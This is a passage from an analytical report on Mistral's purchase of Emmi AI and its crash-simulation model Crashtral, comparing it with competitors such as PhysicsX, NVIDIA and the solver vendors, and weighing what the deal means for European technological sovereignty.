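| PhysicsX | A large collection of car simulations | PX-Car-Aero-v1 | Audi, Leonardo, Rio Tinto |
| Luminary Cloud | A solver that runs on GPUs | SHIFT models | Honda, Northrop Grumman |

### The companies that own the solvers

Other companies were already buying simulation software businesses before Mistral bought Emmi AI. Siemens completed its purchase of Altair, for about $10 billion, in March 2025. Synopsys, which sells software for designing chips, bought Ansys for about $35 billion that July. In September, Synopsys's main rival, Cadence, agreed to pay €2.7 billion for the simulation business of the Swedish company Hexagon. Emmi AI reportedly sold for about 1% of what Synopsys paid for Ansys.

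The more expensive acquisitions were of programs that manufacturers have built their work around. A carmaker that has spent years checking a solver against its own crash tests has good reason to keep it. Its engineers also have scripts, templates and archives in that program's file formats.

Even competitors in AI build on this software. In October 2026 the Swiss company Neural Concept released a product that lets AI agents operate CATIA, NX, ANSA, HyperMesh and Abaqus, five widely used engineering programs (*MCP Bridge*, 2026). Dassault Systèmes owns CATIA and Abaqus, Siemens owns NX and HyperMesh, and Cadence owns ANSA. Mistral also depends on an established vendor, since Altair, now part of Siemens, developed the solver used to generate Crashtral's training data. Mistral used the open-source version, so it does not need a commercial licence from Siemens.

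The vendors can also put AI inside their own solvers, so engineers don't have to change their routine. According to Blockchain.News' *NVIDIA Launches Apollo*, Siemens is integrating NVIDIA's physics models into its flow solver, Simcenter STAR-CCM+. Synopsys uses a neural network's prediction as the starting point for a run of Ansys Fluent, another flow solver. The solver still computes the final result, so a poor prediction makes the run slower but doesn't make the result less accurate. Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA Apollo* reports a speed-up of up to 500 times for Synopsys, but that figure probably includes the gain from running the solver on GPUs.

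Synopsys has concentrated on chips, where heat and mechanical stress can affect the electronics. *Multiphysics moves to the heart of semiconductor design* (Johnston, 2026), a sponsored article, describes how Synopsys combined Ansys simulation with its chip-design software. In December, Synopsys (2026) marked the first anniversary of a strategic partnership with NVIDIA. Synopsys also named NVIDIA, among other companies, when it released the first of these combined products in June.

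Vinci, a startup in the same market, uses AI to simulate heat and other physics in chip design. It raised $250 million in October, as Dina reported in *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation* (2026). Mistral also lists chip packages among its applications, but its only named physics model is for car crashes.

### NVIDIA as supplier and competitor

NVIDIA gives away much of what a company needs to build a competing physics model. Its open-source toolkit, PhysicsNeMo, contains neural network designs and software for preparing data and training models. In July 2026, NVIDIA reorganised it into libraries that AI agents can use directly and added them to a larger toolkit for building engineering agents (NVIDIA, 2026). The announcement also covered Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open language model that companies can adapt to their own data and run on their own computers.

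Samsung uses PhysicsNeMo to predict how heat stresses a chip, on meshes of up to 10 billion cells. Synopsys has used NVIDIA's tools to build an agent that sets up and runs cooling simulations in an Ansys program. This workflow resembles the design loop that Mistral described in May.

NVIDIA also introduced Apollo, a family of open physics models, in November 2025. The companies adopting them include Cadence, Luminary Cloud, PhysicsX, Siemens and Synopsys, according to NVIDIA's *One Giant Leap for AI Physics*. Almost all of Mistral's main competitors can therefore start from the same free models.

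NVIDIA earns money from chips whichever of these companies wins a customer, so it has good reason to support them all. It has invested in PhysicsX and also works with Mistral. NVIDIA and PhysicsX are promoting shared technical standards for physics models in what PhysicsX calls an open initiative. A carmaker that wants a finished crash model and help adapting it would more naturally go to Mistral or PhysicsX, but NVIDIA's free tools make it easier for others to offer the same service.

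### PhysicsX and other specialists

PhysicsX is the specialist most like Emmi AI and is much further along commercially. Jacomo Corbo, a former Formula 1 race strategist, founded it with the physicist Robin Tuluie. *AI scale-up PhysicsX comes to Singapore with ambition to accelerate industrial innovation* (Subhani, 2026) names Audi, the aerospace company Leonardo and the mining company Rio Tinto among PhysicsX's partners. Aerospace and defence are its largest sectors, followed by semiconductors. Corbo tells customers they can keep their existing design tools and solvers, which PhysicsX connects to its models.

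In June 2026, three weeks after Mistral announced the Emmi AI purchase, PhysicsX (2026) raised $300 million at a valuation of about $2.4 billion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Backs $2.4 Billion Startup Building AI for Manufacturing* (2026) put its previous valuation at almost $1 billion. Siemens, an established solver company, invested alongside NVIDIA and now owns part of PhysicsX, which specializes in surrogates. PhysicsX said its revenue had doubled in a year and its customer count had more than doubled, but did not publish either figure.

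The valuation comes to about $8 million per employee. At the reported price, Mistral paid a similar €9 million to €11 million per employee for Emmi AI, which had no published revenue. Investors in this market therefore seem to place a high value on people who can build the models, and Mistral's price was less unusual than Emmi AI's sales record suggests.

PhysicsX's current car model, PX-Car-Aero-v1, predicts drag, lift and the airflow around a car. The company generates the training data itself. *PhysicsX reels in $300M to speed up hardware design with AI* (Deutscher, 2026) describes software that automatically creates variants of selected car designs. PhysicsX then simulates them with Siemens' STAR-CCM+, using the faster averaged method.

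By August, PhysicsX's collection contained 33,203 simulations based on 444 cars, with a median of 88 variants per car, according to its paper *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics, Part II* (2026). Mistral trained Crashtral on slightly more simulations but only eight vehicles, with about 5,000 variants of each.

PhysicsX's tests suggest that pre-training on a wider range of cars reduces the model's error. The company pre-trained versions of the model on different numbers of base cars, then fine-tuned each with 12 simulations from DrivAerML. The error in surface pressure ($E_2$) was 21% without pre-training, about 18% with 12 base cars and about 11% with 192. The number of simulations presumably grew with the number of cars, so the test does not separate the effect of variety from that of more data.

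With a pre-trained model, a carmaker needs to run fewer simulations of its own. PhysicsX tested this on a production SUV, using accurate simulations instead of averaged ones. After fine-tuning on 25 of them, the pre-trained model correctly predicted which of two variants had more drag in 85.6% of pairs, compared with 68.3% for the same network without pre-training and 50% for guessing. PhysicsX estimates that pre-training reduces the number of simulations needed by about 80% for this SUV and by 30% to 70% for DrivAerML. Crashtral needed 59% fewer simulations for an unfamiliar truck, but crashes and airflow are too different for a direct comparison.

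PhysicsX's *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics* (March 2026) reported that leading network designs still generalised poorly to new cars and to simulations from a different solver. It also argued that random splits of public datasets make models look better than they are.

Unlike the published AB-UPT, the company's models also estimate their own uncertainty. They make the same prediction several times with random parts of the network switched off and measure how much the results differ.

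Unlike PhysicsX and Mistral, Luminary Cloud owns a solver, so it can generate training data, train a surrogate and check the chosen designs with its own software. It released the SUV and aircraft data that Emmi AI's researchers used to test AB-UPT. It is working with the American defence company Northrop Grumman on nozzles for spacecraft thrusters. It also has a crash model, but there is no public test of that model and Crashtral on the same vehicles.

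### How long a lead in accuracy lasts

AB-UPT was among the most accurate networks when Emmi AI published it in 2025, but newer designs have beaten it in several tests. One is Transolver-3, a new version of the network that AB-UPT had outperformed on DrivAerML. The paper *Transolver-3* (2026) reports lower errors than AB-UPT on nine of ten measures across two car datasets and one aircraft dataset. The paper's DrivAerML errors for AB-UPT match those Emmi AI published, so poor training of AB-UPT does not explain the result.

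NVIDIA's GeoTransolver, another challenger, gives every layer of the network access to the vehicle's shape, whereas AB-UPT supplies the shape only at the start. *GeoTransolver* (Adams, Ranade and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models on Luminary Cloud's data. The table shows the error in air velocity ($E_1$).

| Test designs | AB-UPT | GeoTransolver |
|---|---|---|
| SUV estates | 2.25% | 1.36% |
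| SUV fastbacks | 2.21% | 1.30% |
| Aircraft, Mach 0.5 | 9.56% | 1.92% |
| Aircraft, Mach 0.85 | 9.51% | 2.00% |

The two were almost equal in predicting air pressure around the SUVs, and AB-UPT predicted surface pressure better on the faster aircraft. Adams and colleagues took AB-UPT's error figures from Emmi AI's October 2025 report instead of running the network themselves, so differences in the choice of test points may explain part of the large gap on aircraft. AB-UPT clearly outperformed GeoTransolver on the racing-car wings that BMW and NVIDIA researchers tested in 2026.

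The networks' ranking changes with the dataset and the training, as it did in CarBench, so customers cannot assume that any of these companies has the best network for their products. The errors are also close enough that good training data may matter more than the choice of network.

Competitors can adopt Emmi AI's ideas. PhysicsX writes that its current car model follows the same broad pattern as Emmi AI's AB-UPT. Emmi AI's licence forbids commercial use of its code, but other companies can write their own version of a published design.

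### OpenAI and Anthropic

Other large AI laboratories have moved into engineering since May 2026, mostly with language models that operate existing tools. On 3 November, OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* presented models that help with mechanical design, circuit boards and simulation. OpenAI said its own hardware teams were already using them.

Six days later, Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) described three devices that the company's model Claude had designed: a speakerphone, a hub for a voice assistant and a handheld virtual pet. The prototypes worked without corrections to their circuits. A little over a year earlier, the models Anthropic tested could not reliably lay out a circuit board. In August the company had also introduced a standard for connecting AI models to laboratory and manufacturing equipment. It works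 with other companies' models, but only a handful of firms had access at first, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (2026).

These systems compete with the agent in Mistral's planned design loop more than with Crashtral. They can prepare a simulation and interpret its results, but a solver or surrogate still has to compute the physics. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's model is better at using engineering software, a carmaker could connect it to a physics model from another company. Once Mistral publishes Crashtral's weights, the carmaker could even connect it to Crashtral, if the licence allows it.

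Bloomberg also counts Amazon founder Jeff Bezos among the competitors in AI for manufacturing. In late 2025 he became co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, a startup developing AI for engineering.

### Does Mistral have a direct equivalent?

Most competitors lack at least one part of the combination, which supports Brandstetter's claim. PhysicsX and Neural Concept have no large language model of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have strong language models, but their engineering announcements are about tool use, not networks that predict physical fields. Synopsys and Siemens own solvers but rely on NVIDIA for some of their language and physics models. Mistral develops both kinds of model, and it trained its largest language model on 3,800 NVIDIA GPUs in European data centres that it operates.

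A manufacturer that gets its language model and physics models from one supplier can sign one contract, run both on its own computers and have the same team adapt them to its data. Mistral can also train its language model to use its physics models well, for example by rewarding it for designs that a solver later confirms. But Mistral has not yet published a test showing that the combination works better than separate products.

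NVIDIA is the clearest exception to the claim that Mistral has no equivalent. It has Nemotron, PhysicsNeMo and Apollo, and it makes the chips that Mistral uses. Mistral sells the technology differently, by sending engineers to manufacturers and adapting models for them. This is a narrower distinction than having no equivalent, and PhysicsX also works closely with its customers.

Synthetic training data gives Mistral limited protection from competitors. Mistral used about 12 million core-hours to simulate vehicle crashes, starting from public vehicle models. At an assumed price of five US cents per core-hour, that would cost $600,000, or 0.2% of what PhysicsX raised in June. A competitor could afford to produce a similar collection, though it would also need engineers to set up and check the simulations.

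Carmakers' own archives would be much harder to replace, because they cover unreleased vehicles, many types of impact and years of comparison with physical tests. But a carmaker that is free to reuse its data could later train a competitor's model on the same simulations, so Mistral would have to keep such customers through the quality of its models and its engineers' work.

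## Does the acquisition make European industry less dependent on foreign technology?

The acquisition makes European manufacturers less dependent on foreign technology for physics models but changes little elsewhere. If Mistral publishes Crashtral's weights in January 2027 as planned, a carmaker can run the model on its own machines, where no foreign government or supplier can switch it off. But Mistral trains its models on American chips and relies partly on foreign capital to build data centres. Emmi AI was already a European company, so the purchase kept its technology under European ownership but did not replace any foreign technology.

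### The case for a European supplier

Europe has large makers of cars, aircraft, chip-making machines and energy equipment. According to Fortune (2026), their know-how and data are among the most valuable and least used resources in AI, and the EU produces 21% of research publications on generative AI. In May 2026, the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mistral and other companies called for Europe to develop and expand industrial AI (Faury, Fouquet et al., 2026).

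Manufacturers also have secrets to protect, such as the designs of unreleased cars in a crash archive. If a carmaker uploads its archive to an American company's cloud, US authorities can demand the data under the Cloud Act, even if it is stored abroad. The carmaker avoids this risk if it runs the model on its own computers.

Mistral calls this approach sovereign AI. Its September 2026 funding announcement, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026), defines the term as control over four things: data that stay inside the organisation, models that customers can adapt, computing that is private and predictable, and finished systems that customers can control and audit.

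In June 2026, the US Commerce Department temporarily cut off foreign access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws. Mensch called this "a validation" of his warnings to customers, according to Nolan (2026) in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* A carmaker whose engineers relied on a hosted crash-simulation model would face the same risk of losing access.

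Mensch also makes an economic argument. In a 15 October essay, he wrote that European companies already pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. According to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he later warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building the most advanced models.

A week before Mistral announced the purchase of Emmi AI, he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry that Europe obviously cannot compete in AI without foreign suppliers (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He described sovereignty as the bargaining power a country gains by producing and exporting some digital services instead of importing them all. Without it, he said, France would become a "vassal state".

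### What would happen if access stopped

The table shows what a carmaker would still depend on others for after downloading Crashtral and fine-tuning it on its own vehicles, and what would happen if that support ended.

| Layer | Main dependence | Effect of losing access |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Mistral has American and Asian shareholders | None at first, but new owners could change later versions |
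| Chips | NVIDIA | Installed GPUs keep working, but the company can't buy more |
| Data centres | Mistral's sites use foreign hardware and some foreign landlords | None for models on the carmaker's own machines |
| Language model | Mistral, or a stronger foreign model | A downloaded model keeps working, a hosted one stops |
| Crash model | Mistral | The downloaded version keeps working, without improvements |
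| Solver | OpenRadioss, or a commercial vendor | The open-source version keeps working; commercial licences may expire |
| Data | American public vehicle models and the carmaker's own archive | None, because the company has copies |
| Staff | Specialists at Mistral | The company loses help with training and testing |

Most of these losses would slow the company down over months or years, but losing access to a hosted model would stop work the same day. A European physics model with downloadable weights removes that risk.

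### Who owns Mistral

Samsung Electronics led Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September 2026 with the existing investor PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission set up the roughly €5 billion fund so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026). The new investors also included Luxembourg, the private equity firm Advent and funds managed by the American company BlackRock.

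Investors in this round put in €3 billion at a €21 billion valuation, so together they received about 14% of Mistral. ASML had invested €1.3 billion a year earlier (The French Tech Journal, *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation*, 2026), which bought about 11% at that round's €11.7 billion valuation. NVIDIA, Mistral's main chip supplier, was already a shareholder by then (Caisse des Dépôts, *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI*, 2025).

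In May, Mensch told the inquiry that American venture capital funds held less than 30% of Mistral. He said he would have preferred European funds, but there were none. Part of the profit on Mistral's shares will therefore go to the United States, even if control stays in France.

Mensch said that Mistral turns down offers to buy it and wants to list on a stock exchange eventually. In September, Landauro and Howcroft reported in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that the company was not discussing a listing at the time. A listing would keep Mistral independent of any single buyer, but investors anywhere could then buy its shares.

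### Chips and data centres

Mistral depends most heavily on foreign suppliers for hardware. It uses NVIDIA GPUs in Dell server racks, with data software from Vast Data, and all three suppliers are American. NVIDIA also supplies much of the software for the engineering loops that the two companies are developing. The more of its code Mistral builds on that software, the harder it will be to switch to another manufacturer's chips.

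Europe has some leverage over the supply of chips, because the most advanced ones require ASML's lithography machines. The physics models also need little hardware, whereas training the next large language model takes thousands of GPUs. Crashtral's largest version takes up about 3 gigabytes and runs on a single GPU, so a carmaker with a few dozen GPUs could keep working for years without new ones.

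Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral assembles and runs the computers in its data centres but relies on partners for the buildings, transformers and cooling. Mistral had a 25-megawatt cluster in Sweden and planned an 80-megawatt site in France for 2027. It also rents data-centre space. Alsop (2026), in *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*, reports that the American company Digital Realty will host a 10-megawatt cluster for Mistral at its Paris South campus.

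The largest project connected with Mistral is Campus IA, a planned data centre of 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts at Fouju, south-east of Paris. NVIDIA and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX are partners in the project. Mensch called Mistral's role "very minor" and its stake tiny. Part of the site will supply Mistral, and part will serve the very large cloud companies whose market share he wants to reduce.

Mistral aims to have one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2029, which Mensch considers too little. He put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion over five years. The September round brought in

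$$\frac{€3\ \text{billion}}{0.86\ €/\$} \approx \$3.5\ \text{billion}$$

or about 7% of that, and Mistral also has to pay for research and staff from the same money. It therefore needs loans and customers who commit in advance. Seven banks have lent it $830 million for a data centre near Paris, and it sold capacity to European industrial groups before the site existed.

In July, Mistral's best-known computing customer, the American company Microsoft, agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. According to the companies' joint release, which AAP published, Mistral is adding capacity with thousands of NVIDIA's latest GPUs, called Vera Rubin. Such exports are the kind of leverage Mensch described to the inquiry, but some of Europe's new capacity will serve a company whose dominance Mistral wants to counter.

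Mensch's figures give a rough idea of how much money a European supplier keeps in Europe. He estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $10 billion a year and can earn about $20 billion. If a manufacturer pays Mistral €100 to use a model hosted there, €50 covers the data centre and €50 remains for research and other expenses. Electricity is only about a tenth of the data centre's cost, and much of the rest goes to foreign hardware makers. By this estimate, buying from Mistral keeps somewhat more than half the money in Europe. Buying from an American provider that only uses European electricity would keep far less there.

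### Models, solvers, data and staff

Mistral's position is weaker in language models than in physics models. Nolan wrote in August that Mistral's models could not compete with the best American ones, or even with some Chinese ones. That month, Mistral said it would also sell access to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mensch defended the decision, saying it gave customers a choice and that regional controls protected their data. A European customer who chooses GLM-5.2 still depends on a Chinese developer for the next version, even if the model runs in Europe.

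The quality of the language model matters most if a manufacturer wants an agent to run the design loop. If the best agent for engineering software is American, a carmaker could keep Crashtral and its crash archive in-house, but the agent would still need information on which design changes to make and how well they worked. Running the agent on the American company's servers would send much of the carmaker's confidential information there. A slightly weaker language model on the carmaker's own machines could then be the better choice.

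Europe was already strong in solvers, thanks to Dassault Systèmes and Siemens, although Sweden's Hexagon agreed to sell its simulation business to the American company Cadence. Physics AI lets manufacturers run solvers less often, which reduces but does not end their dependence on American vendors such as Synopsys.

The training data are partly American in origin, because Mistral used public vehicle models from the US road safety agency. This creates only weak dependence, because Mistral already has the files. Future versions will need data on other vehicles and impacts, which European carmakers have in their own archives.

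Mistral could lose Emmi AI's staff more easily than anything else it bought. Mensch called talent Europe's main advantage in AI and said it would go elsewhere without large, innovative companies to employ it. The purchase gave Emmi AI's researchers such an employer. Mistral also proposes, in a policy playbook, a four-year EU work permit for AI specialists, with a decision within 15 working days. The permit would suit a team like Emmi AI's, whose members came from 11 nations.

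### The open-weights dilemma

Open weights are a manufacturer's best protection against suddenly losing access to a model, but it still depends on the developer. Mensch makes this point about other companies' open models: "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence." A manufacturer that only downloads a model has no say in what the developer releases next, when, or under which licence.

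Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, applies the same argument to Mistral. For a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is also someone else's model, although European law is a real advantage when it comes to which authorities can demand access. Cornelißen's example is Mistral Large 4, which Mistral presented as an open-weight model on 6 October. Mistral had promised the weights by the end of the month, but on 26 October customers were still waiting for them and did not know the licence. Carmakers are now in a similar position with Crashtral, which has a planned release date but no published licence.

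Cornelißen suggests judging independence by how hard it would be to switch suppliers. A carmaker could replace a crash model fairly easily, because it could reuse its own simulations to train a competitor's model and would then only have to check that model and adapt its software. Switching would be harder if its engineers built their whole workflow around Mistral's agent and tools.

Openness also carries a risk for Mistral. Brandstetter has remarked that showing engineering models gives a lot away. The risk is limited for the public version of Crashtral, which was trained on public vehicle models and so contains no customer's secrets. But competitors will be able to study and test it, as PhysicsX did with AB-UPT's published design, and perhaps build on it if the licence allows. American and Chinese carmakers may be able to download Crashtral too, so open weights would make European carmakers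 more independent without giving them an advantage over foreign ones.

A version fine-tuned on an unreleased car is much more sensitive, because its weights reflect how that car's structure behaves. Someone who obtained them might be able to learn something about the design, so a carmaker will keep its version to itself, and probably its best data as well. This limits what openness can achieve, since the public model may stay restricted to public vehicles while the most accurate versions remain inside individual companies. European carmakers could get a better shared model by pooling their simulations, but as competitors they have little reason to.

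### What Austria keeps

Wolfgang Hattmannsdorfer and Alexander Pröll visited Emmi AI in July 2026 while promoting Austria's Industrial Strategy 2035, which aims to make the country one of the world's ten leading industrial nations again. According to APA-OTS, the strategy focuses on faster transfer of research into companies, better access to growth and risk capital, and key technologies such as AI. Hattmannsdorfer wants Austria to develop such technologies, use them in its own industry and sell them worldwide.

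The sale serves the first of these aims as long as Mistral keeps its researchers in Linz. It could help with the second, since Austrian manufacturers can buy Physics AI like anyone else. *Mistral AI*, an article in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin, describes the deal as a sign that Europe's real opportunity in AI lies in mechanical engineering and production. However, any profits from worldwide sales now go to a French company.

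Mensch's testimony contains a good argument against the ministers' optimism. He told the inquiry that when foreign companies fully control European ones, all the revenue goes back to headquarters, and that people should look at where the owner reinvests in research. He had American owners in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a Linz company whose owner is in Paris. He also said that founders who sell their company have, in a way, failed, although he was mainly criticising sales to American buyers.

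Austrian shareholders such as NXAI received part of the sale price, which they can invest in new companies. The research group also gained access to far more computing power than a startup with €15 million could afford. The ministry gave no estimate of the jobs or tax revenue that would stay in the country, so it is impossible to say whether Austria gained or lost overall.

Emmi AI's alternative was to raise more money and stay independent. PhysicsX's funding round in June showed that investors were willing to finance physics models, but PhysicsX was much larger than Emmi AI and is based in London, a major financial centre. Mistral AI's playbook puts Europe's share of global venture capital at 5%, compared with 52% for the United States. Two months after the sale, Brandstetter asked the ministers for growth finance, which suggests that he saw the shortage of capital as an obstacle.

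Linz is also getting a research base that doesn't belong to Mistral, a centre for physical and industrial AI at JKU. Tips' *EU-weit erstes Exzellenzzentrum für physische und industrielle Künstliche Intelligenz an Linzer Universität* describes it as the first of its kind in the EU. The state of Upper Austria supports it, along with five local companies, apparently the steelmaker voestalpine, the plant builder Primetals, the automation company KEBA, the construction group Swietelsky and TGW Logistics. The centre could train people for Mistral's office, these companies or the next startup, which makes it a better safeguard for Austria than a promise from a single employer.

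### European policy

EU policy is more likely to help Mistral's cloud business than its physics models. On 6 May, the heads of seven companies, including Mistral, Airbus and Siemens, demanded simpler rules under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Three weeks later, the Commission was due to present proposals on supporting the chip industry and funding AI infrastructure, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe's Top Tech CEOs Warn Brussels*.

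At the French inquiry, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's director of public affairs, asked for two further changes. She wants the EU to define a sovereign cloud by who controls the provider and which courts have power over its data, so that a European subsidiary of an American company would not qualify automatically. She also wants public buyers to favour European suppliers. Public customers account for about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, but they rarely design cars or turbines, so such a rule would do little to increase Crashtral sales directly.

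### Can Mistral keep pace?

Critics doubt that Mistral can afford to stay close to the leading AI companies. Landauro and Howcroft put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, about 40 times Mistral's. The French Tech Journal reports that Anthropic had raised around $100 billion in 2026 by September, roughly 30 times as much as Mistral's round. Doubts grew in August, when Mistral announced computing capacity mainly for running models rather than training them.

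Mensch answers that Mistral can follow the Chinese laboratories, which have trained strong models with much less money than their American rivals. He said the September round would give Mistral computing power comparable to that of the Chinese laboratories, and in October he announced plans to increase capacity sixfold within a year. Their example shows that the strategy is possible, but Mistral still has to match their results as well as their computing power.

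Others think Europe should not join this race. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, would rather Europe use AI than build the most advanced models, and Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal software company Legora, thinks a competitive European laboratory is unrealistic. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, argues that nobody can dominate the race for long because competitors catch up quickly. It recommends that Europe put more effort into industrial uses, with models fine-tuned on small, specific datasets.

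Jarek Kutylowski, head of the German translation company DeepL, sides with Mensch. He points out that software companies now spend part of their budget on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, money that goes to the United States if the models are American. The same could happen in mechanical engineering if agents take over part of the work. As Cornelißen notes, both sides have a commercial interest, since Mistral and DeepL sell their own models while Legora builds on models it buys.

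Crashtral is an industrial application, as Bruegel recommends, but Mistral trained the model itself instead of paying an American laboratory for one. A physics model needs far less computing than a leading language model, so Europe can compete in this field without matching Anthropic's budget. This also makes it easy for others to enter, including NVIDIA and the American solver companies. Mensch expects long-term partnerships with European manufacturers to protect Mistral's revenue, because American competitors can't easily copy them. He may be right about companies such as BMW and Airbus, but PhysicsX also offers close cooperation.

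Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, proposes a more modest goal. It considers the most advanced AI out of Europe's reach, but argues that Europe needs the ability to build a "good enough" system quickly in a crisis. For crash simulation, this is realistic, because the solver and the vehicle models behind Crashtral are public. A European computing centre with 10,000 free processor cores could repeat Mistral's simulations in

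$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000\ \text{core-hours}}{10{,}000\ \text{cores}} = 1{,}200\ \text{hours} = 50\ \text{days}$$

It would also need GPUs for training, and people who can set up the simulations and check the results. The acquisition keeps one such team in Europe.
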